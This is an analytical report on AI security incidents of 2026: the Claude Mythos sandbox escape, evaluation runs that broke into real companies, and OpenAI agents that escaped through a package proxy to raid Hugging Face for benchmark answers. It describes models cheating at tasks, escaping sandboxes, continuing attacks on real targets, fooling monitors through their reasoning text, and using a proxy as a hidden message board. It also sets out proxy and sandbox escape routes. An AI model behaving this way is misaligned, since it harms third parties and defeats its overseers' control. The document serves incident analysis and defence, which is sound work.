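Three other passages are relevant to what kind of flaw it was, but none identifies it. Anthropic reports that during training, Mythos sometimes bypassed network restrictions to download data that helped it cheat at a task. It tried this in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. Anthropic says the technique "matched" the one used in the escape. If that means the details were the same, the weakness was probably in something the training environments and the test computer shared, such as a network setup. But Anthropic may have meant only that the techniques were of the same general type.

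Outside testers also found that an early version was good at escaping from sandboxes through known vulnerabilities or misconfigurations. In a harder test, it failed to find a new exploit in a properly configured sandbox with modern patches. That was a different sandbox, and Anthropic warns that the model might have done better with a larger computing budget.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day as the system card, comes closest to identifying a kind of flaw. It cites the card's two passages on escapes and says that Anthropic's sandboxes "may sometimes be misconfigured" in a way that could let an attacker as competent as Mythos escape. A misconfiguration is a wrong setting, so the software itself may be sound.

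These passages make a wrong setting or an old, unpatched flaw more likely than a newly discovered bug. They don't settle the matter, because "may sometimes" is vague and a multi-step exploit could combine a wrong setting with a bug.

Anthropic's later engineering post, *How we contain Claude across products*, doesn't name the flaw either. It mentions that a custom proxy, a program that checks outgoing traffic, broke in the company's "most consequential incident". That incident happened in Claude Cowork, an assistant for office work, and was separate from the Mythos escape.

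The details that Mythos posted may have been the best public evidence of the mechanism. In the system card, Anthropic did not name the websites or say whether it had the posts removed. A saved copy, if one exists, would be better evidence than reasoning about sandbox design.

### Blain's conditional argument

In *Mythos and the Unverified Cage*, Blain (2026) analysed the escape without access to the sandbox or its code. He reports guesses in some secondary accounts that the flaw was an arithmetic overflow in the sandbox's networking software. Programs usually store whole numbers in a fixed amount of space, so a result that is too large can wrap round to a much smaller or negative number. If the program then uses that number to check a length or reserve memory, an attacker may be able to read or change data that should be out of reach.

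Blain calls the guess unverified, but says that if the flaw was an overflow, formal verification could have found it before Anthropic put Mythos in the sandbox. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check whether a program can ever do something it shouldn't. Blain's tool, COBALT, turns a piece of code into a logical formula and searches for inputs that would cause an overflow. It returns either such an input or a proof that the formula allows none.

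The argument rests on three assumptions:

- The sandbox's source code was available in C or C++, in a form that COBALT could read.
- The flaw was an arithmetic overflow.
- COBALT's existing checks covered that particular pattern.

Blain also lists findings that would disprove the claim, such as the flaw being of a different class. This is good practice because anyone who later learns how Mythos escaped can tell whether the claim was right.

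Blain's account of the incident is less careful. He dates the test to 7 April and says that Mythos emailed a researcher outside the exercise "without instruction" and tried to conceal evidence. Anthropic says that the simulated user requested the message, which went to the researcher running the test. Anthropic describes cover-ups only in separate incidents. Blain quotes the card's phrase about the exploit, but his reference list doesn't include the card. It has Anthropic's announcement of its programme giving partners access to Mythos, a news story and two Medium posts.

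He could have avoided these mistakes without inside access, since the card was public. One of them affects his argument. He tests the email against six rules from his proposed policy engine and finds that it breaks five, including a rule against acting outside the authorised scope, but messaging the researcher was part of the task.

Blain also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because he works for a formal verification business and the paper includes an invitation to enquire about "formal verification engagements". That is a reason to check his claims closely, just as Anthropic's commercial interest was a reason to check its advice to use AI for defence.

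### "Consistent with" and "shown by"

Readers of the paper can easily confuse three statements: that comparable software contains overflows, that the escape is consistent with an overflow, and that the escape used one.

Blain has good evidence that overflows and related arithmetic errors exist in other software. He describes findings in the encryption library wolfSSL, the messaging program Mosquitto and two NASA flight-software frameworks. A wolfSSL developer confirmed the report and the project merged a fix, though nobody confirmed that the error affected security. Mosquitto's maintainers acknowledged the finding in their program. For the NASA projects, he reports only that he filed disclosures, so his results don't fully support his claim that the receiving teams had acknowledged every finding. None of the four is a sandbox, but such errors are known to be common in C and C++ programs.

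The escape is weak evidence for an overflow. Nothing Anthropic has published rules one out, but the escape is equally consistent with a wrong firewall rule, an unpatched bug of another kind, or an approved service that passes traffic on to the wider internet.

Suppose a reader starts with a 10% probability that the flaw was an overflow. The probability that Anthropic would use the phrase "moderately sophisticated multi-step exploit" might be 0.5 if the flaw was an overflow and 0.4 if it was not. The likelihood ratio is then 1.25, which raises the reader's estimate to about 12%. Anthropic's remark about misconfigured sandboxes is more informative. If its probability is 0.3 for an overflow and 0.6 otherwise, the ratio is 0.5, which lowers the estimate to about 6%.

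Blain's claim that COBALT could have caught the flaw needs his other two assumptions as well. If the code was readable with a probability of 0.7, and COBALT covered the pattern with a probability of 0.8 given that it was, the chance that all three assumptions hold is:

0.065 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.036, or under 4%

These inputs are rough guesses, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. A reader who started with a 50% probability of an overflow would end with about 38%, and with about 22% for all three assumptions being true. The 0.7 probability that COBALT could read the code may be too high. Anthropic runs code for its claude.ai product inside gVisor, isolation software written mainly in Go, which COBALT does not read. Outsiders don't know whether the test computer used gVisor.

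Nobody has established that the escape used an overflow. Blain accepts this through most of the paper, but in a section on future work he writes that the escape "demonstrates" how an attacker can combine flaws, and his example is an overflow in the networking code of the OpenBSD operating system. Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in that code during separate research, and Blain notes earlier in the paper that Anthropic does not identify it as the way out of the sandbox. Someone who read only the later section would mistake a guess for a fact.

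He also ran COBALT on the OpenBSD file and treats the result as support for his assumption about the tool's coverage. COBALT flagged a related pattern, though he doesn't claim that an attacker could exploit it. The scan is evidence of what COBALT can recognise, but not of what was in Anthropic's sandbox.

### Four safeguards that Blain considered missing

According to Blain, four "structural absences" enabled the escape. He infers them mostly from the lack of any mention in public accounts, which is an argument from silence.

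Anthropic's account of the escape is one paragraph long, so it might well have left out a safeguard that existed. Anthropic also redacted parts of the risk update and acknowledges that its after-the-fact monitoring relies "to a significant extent on security by obscurity", which gives it a reason not to publish a full list of defences. But naming a safeguard that Mythos had defeated would have helped show how capable the model was. The table gives rough estimates and the results of applying the formula for silence, starting from even odds that each safeguard existed.

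| Safeguard | How Blain words its absence | Chance of a mention if it existed | Chance it existed, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal analysis of the sandbox's code | Asserted | 0.4 | 38% |
| A check on each action before it runs | Asserted | 0.5 | 33% |
| Review of outgoing content | "No reported" layer | 0.3 | 41% |
| Alerts fast enough to interrupt the model | Asserted | 0.3 | 41% |

Silence alone therefore can't support a flat statement that any of these safeguards was missing. Other evidence changes the picture for each of them.

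**Formal analysis.** Anthropic describes several checks on its infrastructure code, including human review, review by a Claude model and automated tests to confirm that machines which shouldn't communicate can't. The list omits formal verification, which would belong there. Formal verification is rare for software of this kind, so 10% is a more sensible starting estimate of the chance that it was used than 50%, and its omission from the list lowers that estimate to about 6%. Blain is probably right about its absence, mainly because the practice is uncommon.

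**Checks on actions.** Blain writes that no mechanism compared the model's actions with a policy before they ran. Taken broadly, this conflicts with Anthropic's account, in which Mythos got around a network restriction. He may mean only that no program examined each proposed action. Anthropic mentions such a program, Claude Code's auto mode, in its description of another incident on the same list, in which auto mode blocked Mythos from starting a process with extra permissions. If a similar program had failed during the escape, Anthropic would quite likely have mentioned it.

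Blain's wording is accurate when he says only that public accounts describe no layer for reviewing outgoing content. But he includes this among the absences that "enabled" the escape, which treats a lack of reporting as proof that the layer was missing. Better evidence comes from Anthropic's report of rare cases in which Mythos, during ordinary internal use, shared confidential information through web pages that outsiders could open. Anthropic then added protections based on classifiers and proxies, which suggests that the earlier ones were weak or missing. However, the test computer may have had different protections from the systems that staff used.

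The absence of fast alerts has the most support. The posts went out, and the email surprised the researcher. Anthropic also says its automated monitoring of internal use ran after the fact and did not cover most evaluations. But Blain goes too far when he writes that nothing flagged the traffic quickly enough. An alert may have gone off, and staff may have let the test continue because its purpose was to see whether Mythos could escape.

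A missing safeguard is also not necessarily a cause of the failure. A filter on outgoing content would have stopped the posts only if the traffic still passed through it after the exploit. Blain makes this point about the controls he proposes, which may no longer constrain a model once it has escaped.

### What the escape does establish

Reasoning from an outcome can identify the conditions it required. Mythos reached the open internet from a computer that was supposed to reach only a few services. So some route out existed, the model had tools that let it use the route, and nothing stopped the model before it sent the email and published the posts. If Anthropic's report that the escape happened is accurate, these conditions held, whatever the flaw was.

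The conditions also suggest remedies that are sensible even without knowing how Mythos got out. A developer can look for escape routes and close them, using patches, tests of network settings or formal verification. It can also limit what a model would gain by escaping, for example by keeping passwords out of the sandbox, and speed up its alarms.

Choosing between the remedies requires knowing the flaw. If someone had misconfigured a network setting, a simple automated test might have caught it, and a proof that the code had no overflows would not have helped. If Mythos had instead found a new overflow, the settings could have passed every test without revealing it.

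The Cowork incident shows that a barrier can fail without an arithmetic error. Claude followed instructions hidden in a file and used the attacker's credentials to upload a user's files to the attacker's account at Anthropic's own address. Anthropic explains that the proxy correctly identified the address as approved and let the traffic through. More broadly, the company found that standard isolation software held up, while the parts it had built itself were weaker. That is a reason to examine custom components first, though the examples come from commercial products and Anthropic chose which ones to publish.

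Blain recommends in general that developers verify the sandbox as well as train the model to behave, and this advice does not depend on the overflow guess. Mythos tried to escape because the simulated user told it to, so a model that followed instructions better would also have tried. Better training might have prevented the unrequested posts, but a secure sandbox would have prevented both the posts and the escape.

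## The evaluation breaches of 2026: counting incidents and proving a negative

Mythos got out of its sandbox in a test where a simulated user had told it to. Between July and September 2026, four developers acknowledged that their models had broken into real organisations during security tests that nobody had meant to connect to the internet. Those admissions left little doubt that the break-ins had happened, and the disputes were about how many incidents there had been and whether the companies had found them all.

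All four developers had used Irregular, a firm that builds environments for testing how well models can hack. A typical test is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information. The developers believed the test machines had no internet access, but a wrong setting had left some connected.

### How the cases became public

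Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes what Anthropic found. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose domain name matched the name of the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. By publication, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

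OpenAI disclosed a similar case in early August, in which its model attacked a real website that shared a name with the fictional target. The other two developers confirmed their breaches after journalists reported them. Willison (2026), in *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*, records that The Information first reported a breach by Meta's Muse Spark model, which a Meta spokesperson confirmed on 5 August. On 18 September the Wall Street Journal reported that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, and Google confirmed it. Google had known since July but said it had not thought the intrusions warranted disclosure, because Gemini had done no harm and had stopped each time it determined that a target was real.

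Google's admission goes against its own interest, but its claims about harm and stopping do not, and outsiders have no logs to check them against. For this reason, Raftari (2026) treats the details of the Gemini case as provisional in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*. Even if Gemini stopped three times, that is weak evidence of how it usually behaves. In July Anthropic praised its internal research model for stopping once it realised its target was real. Anthropic researchers later re-ran the model from points in the same transcript, and it continued the attack in most of the new runs.

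### One incident or many?

Irregular published its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, in August. It argued that the public disclosures all concerned one underlying issue from "a single evaluation scenario" and were "not materially separate incidents". Later in the post, it connected the question of internet access to "many different recent incidents by multiple organizations".

"Both cannot be true," Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. He objected that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". He is right about that. If burglars enter nine houses through the same type of faulty lock, there have still been nine burglaries. His claim that the two statements are contradictory is weaker, because the "many different" incidents could include cases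 unrelated to Irregular, such as the Hugging Face intrusion.

Irregular's account conflicts more clearly with that of Anthropic, which wrote that each of its three July incidents involved a different scenario. Irregular may have been thinking only of the name clash, because it says that models from several customers attacked the same domain. But the name clash doesn't explain the malicious package or the scan of 9,000 targets.

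The table counts the Irregular cases in five ways.

| Unit | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Google | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying flaw | Open internet access | The same | The same | Probably the same | 1 |
| Developer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Incident, as the developer reported it | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Run | 7 | At least 1 | At least 1 | At least 1 | At least 10 |
| Organisation affected | 4 or more | 1 | 1 | 3 | Roughly 6 to 23 |

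Anthropic's figures include a fourth incident that it disclosed in September. The runs outnumber the incidents because Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs, which Anthropic counts as one incident.

The number of victims is the least certain figure. The developers' figures add up to nine, but if the name clash led all four developers' models to the same company, there were only about six. Including the other 14 systems that ran the malicious package raises the total to 23, assuming no overlap and that each system belonged to a different organisation. Anthropic does not count those 14 as victims, though its model's code ran on them. The total could exceed 23, because Anthropic says that the fourth incident affected "third parties" without giving a number.

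Which count to use depends on the question. An engineer repairing the test environment needs the number of flaws, someone deciding whom to notify needs the number of victims, and someone studying the models' behaviour needs the number of runs. The number of flaws doesn't show how long each one lasted. If the fourth incident, which dates from January, came from the same flaw as the others, that flaw went unnoticed for about six months.

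The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* counted by flaw, describing a problem in the supply chain for evaluations "rather than four independent model failures". Irregular likewise wrote that the name-clash incident revealed nothing notable about any particular model's behaviour. But the break-ins also required the models' decisions, just as Amazon's December outage probably required Kiro's.

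An experiment supports this. Anthropic built a simulated test with the same kind of misconfiguration and ran several models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The environment was the same for all of them, so the difference must come from the models. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the percentages may not apply to real systems.

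In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because it thought Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. It withdrew that description in September, saying it should not have made such strong claims based solely on "what Claude said it believed". It now thinks the models were reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Anthropic had full access to the transcripts, yet made the same mistake as outsiders who trusted Grok's explanations of itself.

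Irregular's account of the flaw is also less clear than its count suggests. It attributes the name clash to human oversight, adds that the domain was not widely known, and lists among its lessons that new domains can appear after a test has been designed. Woodward objected that only one of these could be the actual cause. The first two are compatible, because a reviewer can easily overlook an obscure domain. The third would apply only if somebody had registered the domain after the test was designed, but Irregular says its initial review missed the connection, which suggests that the domain already existed.

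### The incident that the first search missed

Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 runs. The company did not claim that the three incidents were the only ones, but a reader could easily have assumed so after a search of that size. On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into real systems.

To publish quickly, Anthropic relied on an AI agent for the July search. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and had agreed to investigate.

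The value of "we found no others" depends on two quantities. Coverage is the share of relevant sessions that the search includes, and sensitivity is the share of incidents in those sessions that it recognises. Suppose a company searches 90% of its sessions and recognises 80% of the incidents in them. The chance that it misses a real incident is:

1 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 0.28, or 28%

If there were four incidents, the chance of missing at least one would be 1 − 0.72⁴, or about 73%. If the search finds nothing, the odds that a particular suspected incident happened are multiplied by 0.28, so an initial probability of 50% falls to about 22%.

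Better detection can't make up for poor coverage. Even with perfect sensitivity, the company in the example would miss 10% of incidents. Anthropic's January case was a failure of coverage, so reading the 141,006 runs more carefully would not have revealed it. Raftari also concludes that an audit's coverage limits its credibility.

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity".

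This is much stronger evidence than the July review, mainly because its coverage is much wider. The search's sensitivity is harder to judge. It found all four known incidents, which is encouraging, but a search that recognised only half of all incidents would do that about 6% of the time. The known incidents may also have been easier to find than average, since the earlier search had already caught three of them.

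Anthropic's tests of its monitoring software give a more specific reason for doubt. One of its monitors, also a Claude model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the malicious-package incident, because Mythos 5's reasoning text led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning text, the monitor flagged about 50%. The monitor would probably have missed the internal research model's incident if that model had not itself mentioned the harm. The September search did recognise both incidents, but any search that uses one model to read another's transcripts could miss a case in which the model under review never acknowledged doing anything wrong.

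The phrase "of similar or worse severity" also did not rule out lesser incidents, and Anthropic disclosed some a month later. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) quotes a 9 October post in which Anthropic said it had still found nothing as serious as the earlier break-ins but had then looked for milder cases. In one, a model that could not use a practice version of a government form filled in the real one. In another, Claude sent an invented tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia to a real website, where a spam filter stopped it. These cases don't contradict the September statement, but shortening it to "Anthropic found no other incidents" would have been wrong.

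Press accounts disagree about when the models submitted the visa forms. PJ Media, a conservative American outlet, cites a State Department official for 19 applications in August 2025 and one in May 2026. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*, which has a weaker source, puts the 19 in August 2026. If the later date were right, Anthropic's models would have submitted most of the forms after the company had learned that its tests were reaching real systems.

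An independent investigation would help because somebody other than Anthropic would decide which records to examine. Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees about confidential matters. Two other pieces of METR's work on Anthropic could be confused with that investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. METR's report of 5 November is about how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its research, and is separate from the investigation of the break-ins, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

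### Claims that no observation can refute

Better searches reduce the chance of a missed incident but can't bring it to zero. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, described the general problem in *Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016). One successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation shows that it is secure, because the next attack may succeed.

Herley's main conclusion is that no evidence can refute a claim that a precaution is necessary. For example, to refute the claim that a test is unsafe unless somebody monitors it in real time, a critic would need an unmonitored test that was safe. If the critic points to one that finished without trouble, a defender can reply that nobody has discovered the break-in yet. That reply is hard to dismiss after the January incident, which Anthropic discovered about seven months late. By contrast, a single break-in despite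 a precaution refutes the claim that the precaution is sufficient. Herley argued that security advice therefore tends to accumulate, since new attacks can justify adding a precaution but no evidence can justify removing one.

The statement "we have no evidence of a breach" is different because it describes what the speaker knows, so it would be true even if the speaker had never looked. Irregular wrote that it had no evidence of "a customer's systems being breached or customer's data being leaked". Its customers are the AI developers, so the statement doesn't cover the organisations that their models attacked. Woodward thought it was "probably true as intended" but that its position in the post could mislead. As with Microsoft's denial over EchoLeak, the statement's value also depends on what Irregular searched.

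Claims that a "properly hardened" environment held can become circular. Anthropic believes the four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. That is very likely true, since a model can't attack a company it can't reach. But if people call an environment properly isolated only when nothing escapes from it, no escape can count against the claim that proper isolation works.

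Developers can avoid this by describing the protections before the test and then reporting the number of attempts. Suppose a model tries 100 times to escape from a fully specified sandbox and never succeeds. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to work, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The developer could fairly report that this sandbox withstood 100 attempts by this model, but not that the sandbox is secure. A more capable model would need a new test.

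Woodward also complained that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader", which is slightly too strong. It is true of much of Irregular's account, including its statement that there are "no active issues today" and its undated promises of better monitoring. But readers could compare the claim about a single scenario with Anthropic's report. Irregular also said that it had timed the post to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", and within weeks Google confirmed that its model was involved too. Irregular may have meant "relevant" narrowly, but anyone who took the phrase to mean that every developer involved had commented would have counted three developers when there were four.

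*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported on 7 August that Irregular declined to say whether the flaw had affected any other clients. Like most refusals to comment, this was weak evidence, but it was a good reason to write "at least three developers", which would have remained correct after Google's confirmation.

The critics' statements need checking as well. The Record reported that Irregular had not said whether affected third parties had been notified, but Irregular states in its post that it had ensured they were. Irregular may have added that sentence later, or The Record may have overlooked it. A dated copy of the post would show which happened.

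### Why the disclosures don't give a failure rate

In Anthropic's July figures, six of 141,006 runs were affected, which is about 0.004%, or one in 23,500. The news site BTW Media warned against treating this as a universal failure rate, because 141,006 is the scope of a review.

The number covers runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Estimating how often a model with an open connection attacks a real target requires the number of runs in which the connection was actually open, which Anthropic has not published. The original fraction is also out of date, because the discovery in September added one affected run and an unknown number of unaffected ones. Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 "advanced simulations", but doesn't define "advanced" or give the number of incidents or simulations.

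The UK government's AI Security Institute did publish both the number of incidents and the number of attempts for its own tests. According to the report that Willison quotes, it found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts at two challenges. If no attempt had more than one instance, that is a rate of about 16%, more than 3,600 times the figure from Anthropic's July review. The two figures measure different things, because the institute deliberately gave its agents internet access and included failed attempts to attack people and organisations, whereas Anthropic counted only successful break-ins. The 16% figure is useful for those two challenges, with those models and settings, but it is no better than Anthropic's as a general rate.

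Selective reporting is another problem, and a larger sample would not solve it. Google disclosed nothing until a newspaper asked, because it considered its cases harmless. If other companies apply the same rule, the public record will contain too few incidents and too large a share of harmful ones. Suppose there are 10 harmful incidents and 50 harmless ones, and companies disclose 90% of the harmful ones and 20% of the harmless ones. The public would learn of 9 harmful incidents and 10 harmless ones, so 47% of the disclosed incidents would be harmful, compared with 17% of all incidents.

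The same problem affects comparisons between developers. Anthropic has reported more incidents than Meta, but it has also described a search of 481 million transcripts, while Meta's public account is a short statement from a spokesperson. The published counts can't show how much of the difference comes from how the models behaved, how many tests each company ran, how thoroughly each searched or how much each chose to disclose.

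## The Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026: what was known without OpenAI's records

Hugging Face noticed its intruder, unlike the two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July, and published an account of the attack five days before OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible. Over the next few weeks, outsiders could read statements from both companies, and some examined files that the agents had left on public websites. Outsiders had to do without OpenAI's records until 26 August, when OpenAI published a technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presented findings from inside the company.

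### An intruder that nobody could name

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, described a break-in that had spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and taken several credentials. Hugging Face's staff used an AI model to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. They concluded that an autonomous agent system had carried it out "end to end" and that the system appeared to be built on software for security research. They did not know which language model the system used.

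A reader could be nearly certain that the break-in had happened, because a company has no reason to invent a failure of its own security and report it to law enforcement. The account of its extent was provisional. Hugging Face was still checking whether customers' data was involved, and its post mentioned both "tens of thousands of automated actions" and the 17,000 recorded events in the same sentence. The post established only the type of actor involved, and Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published on 20 July, rightly attributed even that to the company.

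There was still good evidence that the intruder was an AI agent. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published a post-mortem on 27 July with input from nearly 700 heads of corporate security. According to iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise*, the intruder kept repeating actions that had already worked, followed skilled moves with malformed commands and filled the logs with thousands of lines of incoherent text. A person with the skill to break in would hardly ever behave like this.

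The summary of the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) also states that "No human directed the attack." Signs of automation can't establish this, just as they couldn't for the matplotlib agent. By 27 July there was a better reason to believe it, because OpenAI had admitted that the software was its own and what the software had been doing.

### Why the logs did not identify OpenAI

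A victim's logs record what reached the victim's machines, including commands, times, accounts and network addresses, but these may not identify who is responsible. The agents attacked from a machine that an unknown third party had set up on Modal, a cloud computing service, so tracing the addresses would have led to Modal and then to that third party. Stolen credentials point to their rightful owners rather than the attacker. The agents also passed instructions through public web services that thousands of other people use.

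The commands did not help identify the model either, since a command looks the same whichever model writes it. The prompts and reasoning text would have identified the model, but only OpenAI had them.

OpenAI was running its own models, with their safeguards deliberately reduced for a test of hacking ability. Hugging Face had wrongly suggested either a hosted model that somebody had jailbroken, meaning tricked out of its safeguards, or an unrestricted open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The company reasoned from what the model would do and overlooked that a developer can reduce its own model's safeguards. Its observation about security research software was much closer to the truth, because a test of hacking ability is a form of security research.

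OpenAI and Hugging Face identified the source of the attack when they compared records. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs their exchange from a talk OpenAI gave in August. On 16 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask about the attack, apparently as a worried customer. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to revoke some Hugging Face credentials it had found while investigating its own systems. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them after the attack.

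Hugging Face knew what the intruder had done with those credentials, and OpenAI knew which of its systems had held them. Until then, OpenAI had known little more about the attack than any other outsider.

### OpenAI's admission

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) said that the intruder was a combination of GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". OpenAI had been testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models try to turn known software flaws into working attacks. The test machines had no direct internet access and could only install software packages through an internal proxy. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the proxy, moved through OpenAI's research systems until they reached a machine with internet access, and went to Hugging Face for the test solutions.

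The admission settled the intruder's identity about as firmly as a public statement can, because it was against OpenAI's interest and Hugging Face, whose logs could have contradicted it, endorsed it. Other parts of the post deserved less trust. OpenAI offered the reassurance that its security team had discovered the activity "internally", but did not say when.

Reuters soon reported, according to Smith's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face*, that the intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July and that OpenAI did not connect its agent to the attack until several days later. OpenAI replied that the report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify any. The denial was almost useless to outsiders because they could not tell which claim to change. Later accounts support Reuters on both points. Hugging Face said that the agents entered its systems on 11 July and that it expelled them on 13 July,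 and OpenAI said in its own talk that it made the connection on 20 July.

There was also speculation about which unreleased model was involved. Alderson, in *The first known runaway AI agent*, called it "almost certainly GPT6". OpenAI added on 28 July that the model was a research prototype never intended for release, and later said that Astra, the model it launched as GPT-6 in September, was not involved. Willison's description of 22 July, which said only that the model was "as-yet undisclosed", needed no correction.

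### Guessing the flaw in the proxy

OpenAI had identified the component that failed, but at first it named neither the product nor the type of flaw. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, worked from the two companies' statements and the paper that had introduced ExploitGym in May. According to that paper, test machines may install packages and fetch a few programming tools, but all other outside connections are blocked. The kind of route OpenAI's test left open had therefore been publicly documented for two months.

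Willison recognised a common design, in which a proxy forwards requests to an approved list of sites, but did not guess what was wrong with it. He suggested three ways the agents might have entered Hugging Face, and thought the most likely was through an outdated version of one of its software libraries. The account he summarised in August involves different weaknesses.

Alderson went further on the proxy. His undated post discusses OpenAI's 21 July announcement and treats the product as unknown, so he probably wrote it before OpenAI named the product on 28 July. A dated copy would be better evidence, because he could have edited the post after that.

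Alderson noted that companies use package proxies to control which software their engineers install, and that the proxies aren't designed to contain a program that is trying to escape. The two dominant products, Nexus and Artifactory, will both fetch material from arbitrary websites if an administrator configures them to. He added that such products had a long history of server-side request forgery flaws, which let an attacker make a server fetch an address of the attacker's choosing. OpenAI had presumably restricted its proxy, so he inferred that the escape required a bug, though probably an unremarkable one.

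The product was JFrog's Artifactory, one of two candidates Alderson had listed without claiming to know which it was. He was partly right about the type of flaw. According to Willison's August timeline, the agents first got indirect internet access on 26 May through a request forgery. The July breakout used another unknown flaw, which let them run their own commands on the proxy.

Alderson's result is better than Blain's guess about the Mythos escape, mainly because Alderson knew which component had failed and could draw on the record of similar products. Blain did not know whether the failure was in software at all. Alderson also noted that the proxy was only the foothold and that getting out took further steps inside OpenAI's network.

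Public evidence could mislead even after OpenAI had named the product. Willison (2026) reported on 28 July that JFrog's notes for the repaired version listed eight flaws credited to OpenAI staff. OpenAI said that its models had found additional flaws during the review afterwards, so readers could not tell from the notes how many the agents had used to escape.

### What Hugging Face's timeline added

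Hugging Face published a detailed technical timeline on 27 July. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian, quotes its main figures. Hugging Face was able to recover about 17,600 actions, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. They span just under four and a half days, of which about two and a half were inside Hugging Face's own systems.

Outsiders now had a reliable sequence of events at Hugging Face, but they still did not know what had happened at OpenAI before 9 July. The earliest action that Hugging Face recovered may also not have been the agents' first. Ticong (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute*, reports that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, publicly asked OpenAI to release the agents' traces. Even with thousands of recovered actions, his company could not see what the agents had been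 instructed to do or why they had chosen each step.

The timeline's reassurances were limited in scope. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, points out that Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in the software it shipped, but that the agents had obtained the permissions needed to make such changes. He also warns against treating "five datasets" as the size of the intrusion, because that number covers only customers' content. The agents also reached an internal database, several clusters of machines and some source code.

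Hugging Face and OpenAI both corrected or added to their accounts, and they dated most of the changes. Dubach links to Hugging Face's edits, and OpenAI put its updates at the top of its post.

| Subject | Earlier account | Later account |
|---|---|---|
| The unreleased model | A "pre-release model" (OpenAI, 21 July) | An internal prototype, never meant for release (28 July) |
| Other services | Not mentioned by OpenAI | The models used exposed credentials for four accounts on four services (28 July) |
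| Duration | Less precise wording from Hugging Face | About four and a half days in all, about two and a half inside Hugging Face (after 27 July) |
| The outside machine | Less clear about who ran it | An unknown third party had set it up, and ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in OpenAI's test (30 July) |
| The customer datasets | Wording that implied answer keys | Names and files that suggest a connection to benchmark solutions (30 July) |

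The change to the datasets matters most, because it affects whether the agents got the answers they were looking for. OpenAI had written on 21 July that the agents "successfully" found ways to reach secret information they could use to cheat. iTnews reports that the Cloud Security Alliance thought the agents had failed, because they took partial answers to a different benchmark, CyberGym. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's milder wording, which mentions both benchmarks. The statements are compatible if the agents found something relevant but not the answers they needed. In August, a careful writer could say that the agents had looked for solutions, but not that they had obtained them.

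### The Black Hat talk

At the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, OpenAI gave its fullest account before the technical report. Willison's timeline, built from the video, begins on 7 May. On 8 May, an agent with an impossible task tried to attack the proxy and failed, but discovered that it could store files there. A few days later, another agent left a note in the proxy asking whether anyone had a file missing from its task. Other agents found the note and began to use the proxy as a message board.

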